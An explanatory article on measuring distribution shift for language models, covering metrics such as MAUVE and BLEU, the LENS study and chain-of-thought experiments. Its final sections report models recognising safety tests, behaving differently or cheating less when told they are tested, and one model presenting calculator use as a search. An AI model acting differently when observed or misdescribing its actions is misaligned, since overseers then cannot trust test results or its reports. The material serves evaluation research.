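The developer of an X-ray classifier can usually provide the training images, so an evaluator can measure how far the test images are from them. Language models learn from hundreds of billions of words or more, and the developers of most leading models do not disclose what text they used. Training also has several stages, each with its own distribution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that succeed. A prompt can therefore resemble the pretraining data and still be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

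### Edit distance and meaning

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In the table, each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word. The table also shows a simple distance in meaning, which is 0 if a sentence gives the same answer as the original to the question "May the patient have aspirin the day before the operation?" and 1 if it gives the opposite answer.

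| Sentence | Edit distance from the original | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The patient may take aspirin before surgery. (original) | 0 | 0 |
| The patient may not take aspirin before surgery. | 1 | 1 |
| Aspirin is allowed ahead of the operation. | 7 | 0 |

Adding one word reverses the advice, while replacing all seven words preserves it. A model that reads the second sentence correctly must change its answer, but that change would be counted as an error in a robustness curve that assumes a constant label. This problem arises in text with even the smallest possible edit, whereas in images it arises only with large perturbations. Edit distance therefore suits changes such as typos, as long as the evaluator checks that each edited text still has the same correct answer.

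Evaluators can also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. Embeddings depend less on exact wording, but evaluators should first test them on pairs like these, because the first two sentences share a topic and almost all their words, so their embeddings may be similar.

### Real prompts across time, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared whole sets of prompts. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their data. They kept the first prompt and answer from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

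- Time: 12 periods of equal size, which they call months. A model trains on prompts up to one month and answers prompts from a later one.
- User group: eight groups, based on when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. IP addresses stand in for users.
- Place: nine cities, states or regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 pairs of training and test data, with 27 different training sets. The team fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on each training set, producing 81 models. They also fine-tuned comparison models on data from the same source as the test prompts, excluding the test prompts. In each setting, both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or called a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4o chose the comparison model's answer.

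To measure distance, Seegmiller and Preum took 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts and applied four measures.

**MAUVE** sorts the prompts' embeddings into clusters and compares how each dataset divides among them. If P and Q are the two lists of cluster shares, it forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1 and plots the points

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R))),

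where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Comparing each dataset with a mixture keeps the divergences finite even if some clusters contain prompts from only one dataset. Identical shares score 1, and with c = 5, datasets with no cluster in common score 0.004. Suppose half the training prompts ask for code and half for stories, while the test prompts are 90% code and 10% stories. With one cluster for each kind, MAUVE is about 0.67.

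**The depth-based score** uses each prompt's depth, which measures how similar the prompt is to the training prompts in general. The score is the probability that a random test prompt has at least as much depth as a random training prompt. It is 0.5 without a shift and lower if the test prompts are unusual. But the score can also be 0.5 with a shift, for example if half the test prompts are extremely typical and half are extremely odd.

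**Perplexity** measures how badly the fine-tuned model predicts the test prompts. It is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gives each token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

**BLEU** measures text overlap by combining the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in one dataset that also occur in the other, with a penalty for short texts. It has the same weakness as edit distance. Five of the six two-word sequences in the original aspirin sentence recur in the reversed one, and none recur in the paraphrase.

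The table gives the averages over the three base models. Higher values mean more similarity, except for perplexity.

| Setting | MAUVE | Depth-based score | Perplexity | BLEU | Loss rate | Win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
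| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

User groups are closest to the training data and places are furthest from it by all four measures, yet their loss rates are almost the same. Time is between them in distance but has by far the lowest loss rate. Within the time setting, distance and loss rate both grew as the gap between training and test months widened.

Perplexity was the least useful measure. User groups were slightly more predictable than random splits. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard to predict. The reported values are below 1, which is impossible under the usual definition of perplexity, so they must be on another scale.

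The depth-based score depended on which model supplied the embeddings. For shift over time, it averaged 0.50 with Llama3-8B, which indicates no shift. With the two Qwen models it averaged 0.42 and 0.40, which indicates a larger shift than between user groups. MAUVE varied less, staying between 0.51 and 0.55 for all three models.

### Why similar user groups had such high loss rates

The loss rate for shifts over time is low partly because of the choice of comparison model. Two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose 42% of contests, so a 44% loss rate is close to an even match. Losses exceed wins by 7 percentage points for time, 85 for user groups and 87 for places.

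In the time setting, the two models train on data from overlapping months. When the test prompts come from month 5, for example, one model may train on a sample from months 0 to 2 and the comparison model on a sample from months 0 to 5. Half of the comparison model's data then comes from the same months as the other model's, and only a sixth comes from the test month. For user groups and places, the comparison model trains only on data from the test group, and the other model trains on none. The results therefore do not show that the passage of time does less harm than a change of users. It would be fairer to train the comparison model on the test month alone, which is possible because each month has about 40,000 prompts. Seegmiller and Preum's overall loss rate of 73% averages over these unlike comparisons.

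This overlap does not explain why user groups lost as much as places, and neither does prompt difficulty, because both models answered the same prompts. Better training data in some groups cannot explain it either. The settings include every pair of groups in both directions, so better data would produce a win in one direction and a loss in the other, but the average win rate was only 2%.

Near-copies are a more plausible explanation. Some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. The team removed exact repeats, but a template with one new word counts as a new prompt, so the comparison model may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. This would hardly affect MAUVE, which compares the share of prompts in each cluster. As with molecules, the similarity of each test item to its nearest training item would be more informative.

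But loss rates were nearly constant across the 56 user-group settings. If templates were the main cause, the rates should have been much lower when the test prompts came from light users, whose requests were more varied. For each base model, the standard deviation of the loss rate across settings was 2 to 4 points, and chance alone would produce about 3 with 100 prompts per setting. MAUVE varied widely over the same settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.19.

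Such uniform losses across these settings suggest a shared cause, possibly in the procedure. LENS has a random-split baseline for distance but none for loss rate. Such a baseline would compare two models trained on separate random samples from the same user group. They should beat each other equally often, so a large imbalance would point to a fault. A judge's bias towards the comparison model's position on the page is unlikely to be the cause, since the contests over time were nearly even.

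There is some sign that distance matters when the shift is between places. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and models trained on Tokyo's prompts had a loss rate of 77% on California's, compared with an average of 88%. One pair out of 72 is weak evidence, though, and most of the other pairs have MAUVE scores so close to the minimum that the scores are of little use for ranking them.

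### Which training data to measure from

LENS measures distance from the fine-tuning data. This suits its purpose because the two models in each contest share a base model and differ only in fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes an open model for customer service is in the same position and has the fine-tuning data needed to measure this distance. But a prompt far from the fine-tuning data may still be familiar from pretraining, so doing well on it is not evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar requests.

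As with the protein structures, test data from after the training cutoff may still resemble the training data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on data from after their cutoffs. Models whose pretraining data included earlier Wikipedia traffic did better on later Wikipedia traffic, but the effect was weak and came from a single source, so it could have another cause.

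An evaluator who knows nothing about the training data can use a different reference set, such as last month's prompts to the deployed model. The distance then measures how much usage has changed, not how far the new prompts are from the training data.

### Searching open training data

A few developers publish their pretraining data, and researchers can search it for pieces of a test item. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) took every six-word sequence in a statement, counted how often it occurs in the training data of the open model OLMo 2, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. The result correlated strongly with perplexity. This supports using perplexity as a rough substitute when the data are unpublished, although the LENS results show that perplexity can miss shifts that other measures detect.

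The average can hide unfamiliar parts of a text. A statement with four sequences that occur 0, 0, 0 and 1,000 times gets the same score as one whose four sequences each occur 250 times. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) instead estimated the probability of each word from the words before it, using counts from the model's own training data. If a long sequence never occurs in that data, the method uses a shorter one, so one stock phrase does not make the whole text look familiar.

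Searching training corpora can also test whether leakage explains a result. Larger language models are worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read each word, and one possible reason was that the larger models had memorised the test passages. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) searched two open training corpora for five collections of such passages and concluded that leakage was not the cause.

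*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) kept the test fixed and changed the training data. It trained models of the same size on equal amounts of text from different open corpora, then compared accuracy with the cross-entropy

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ q(w),

where p(w) is the frequency of word w in the test and q(w) its frequency in the corpus. H is higher when the test uses words that are rare in the corpus. The table gives results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

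| Corpus | Share of test vocabulary that occurs in the corpus | Cross-entropy (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 99.99% | 11.19 | 73.7% |
| DCLM | 99.99% | 11.55 | 70.2% |
| C4 | 99.98% | 11.65 | 60.8% |

All three corpora contain nearly every word in the test, so checking whether a word occurs barely distinguishes them. Cross-entropy ranks the corpora correctly by accuracy but does not predict the size of the accuracy differences. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differ by 0.35 bits, and accuracy is 3.5 points lower with DCLM. DCLM and C4 differ by only 0.10 bits, but accuracy is 9.4 points lower with C4. FineWeb-Edu also consists of pages chosen for their educational value, which may help with science questions for reasons unrelated to word frequency.

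### Small models with known training data

Researchers can completely control the distance between training and test data by training small models from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They call their approach a "data distribution lens" because it uses this distance to explain why the reasoning succeeds or fails.

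Their tasks apply operations to short strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The team trained the models on some combinations of operations and tested them on others. The edit distance and BLEU in the table compare the model's output with the correct output, so they measure performance, not the size of the shift.

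| Test task | Exactly correct | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The shape of the robustness curve depends on which part of the output is scored and how. The share of exactly correct outputs drops to almost zero at the first increase in shift, while BLEU declines gradually. Some models learned to change letters and then move them, and were tested on doing so in the opposite order. They got every chain of steps wrong but every final answer right, because the order of the two operations does not affect the result. On another new combination, the models wrote all the steps correctly but almost always gave a wrong answer.

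Zhao and colleagues define distance as total variation (TV) and prove that, apart from a term for sample size, the expected test loss is at most the training loss plus 2B × TV, where B is the largest possible loss. The bound gives no information once TV reaches 0.5, because the loss can never exceed B. TV also predicted performance poorly in another of their experiments, where the models quickly learned an unseen task that made up only 0.015% of the data in further training. If the old and new tasks do not overlap, adding that share reduces TV only from 1 to 0.99985. Performance improved despite this small change because the task had entered the support of the training distribution.

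They also inserted, deleted or replaced single tokens in the questions. Although each change was a single edit, insertions did the most harm, and changes to the letters or operation names mattered more than changes to the surrounding instructions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning largely reproduces patterns from the training data. They found similar trends after fine-tuning two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same tasks. But the tasks are far narrower than ordinary language, and training on only a few combinations of operations does little to make a model learn a general rule. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models can't be tested directly because their training data is undisclosed.

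Other small models do generalise. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow chains of links. The training examples needed at most four steps, but the model solved every test example, including those that needed up to 11. In both studies, the researchers controlled exactly how the test went beyond the training data, so distance alone does not determine whether a model will fail.

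### Unfamiliar or just difficult

An 11-step problem is both less familiar and harder than a four-step one, so if a model fails on it, the evaluator cannot tell whether unfamiliarity or difficulty was the cause. A question can also score as familiar and still be hard. "What is the ten-thousandth prime number?" consists of common words and has a low perplexity, but it is hard to answer without a computer.

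One way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty is to include unfamiliar items that are easier than the familiar ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of two to six letters. The models failed even on three-letter strings, often by adding a letter to make four. A three-letter string is no harder than a four-letter one, so unfamiliarity must be the cause.

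Another way is to compare the model with one trained on similar items, as LENS and the climate-emulator study do. Someone testing a finished commercial model cannot retrain it. They can instead write pairs of problems that need the same steps, one in a common form and one in an unusual form, and measure the difference in accuracy within each pair.

### Telling safety tests from real use

For safety testing, the most important distance is between the test prompts and the prompts a model will receive in use. Researchers have measured it, usually for another purpose, by asking language models to tell the two apart. The language model acts as the classifier in a classifier-based distance, and its success at this task gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between test and deployment prompts.

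*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the detector. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The total variation distance between each group and the real conversations is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935, close to the maximum of 1.

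Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUROC also implies a lower limit,

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)),

which is 0.31 for the weakest detectors and 0.53 for the strongest. One reason for the lower figures may be that the real transcripts included many coding sessions. The ChatGPT conversations contained no traffic from OpenAI's coding tool, so its detector could partly rely on the kind of task.

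Like the classifier that recognised hospitals by marks on the X-rays, a detector can succeed for reasons unrelated to how a model will behave. One detector, GPT-5.2, relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them. Every detector rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. If the real and test transcripts come from different models, part of the measured distance is a difference in writing style, so both should come from the same model family.

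The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected real coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute's staff. With these sessions, an evaluator can separate differences in the task from differences in the software environment by running the same task in both environments and checking whether detection drops.

Asking models directly matters because they rarely mention unprompted that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal features of six open models. A simple linear measure separated WildChat prompts from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty showed no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal score hardly predicted which answers showed such a sign. In the Olmo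 models, the separation existed after pretraining and grew with fine-tuning, so neither stage alone is the right reference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use, and warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

### What the distance means for safety results

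At a distance of 0.935, the total-variation bound would allow a failure that occurs in 1% of test runs to occur in more than 94% of real runs. The test result alone cannot rule out this increase, so an evaluator also needs evidence about how behaviour changes.

The direct evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the risk. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

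In another experiment, a model cheated less when it was told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but only the line changed, so the line must have caused the drop.

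Comparisons without such an intervention are harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. The tasks that aroused suspicion may also have had more obvious dangers. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Of the studies that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews, some found large changes in behaviour and others found almost none.

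An evaluator therefore cannot correct a safety score by a fixed amount to account for the distance between the test and deployment. A better approach is to reduce that distance. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as running the model inside the same software real users have, or replaying real sessions and adding a test request at the end.

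Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last answer with one written by the new model. The detector's rate of suspicion for these simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones. They used the simulations to predict how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. The predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 when the simulations started from recent conversations, and 2.44 when they started from WildChat, whose conversations were at least a year older and came from different users. Prompts closer to deployment gave better predictions, although this compares only two sources.

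Some predictions were inaccurate even though the prompts were realistic. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, which is the sort of simple baseline a validation procedure should include. However, it was more accurate than this baseline for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half.

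A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Evaluators still need artificial tests to provoke such rare failures, even though models can easily recognise those tests.
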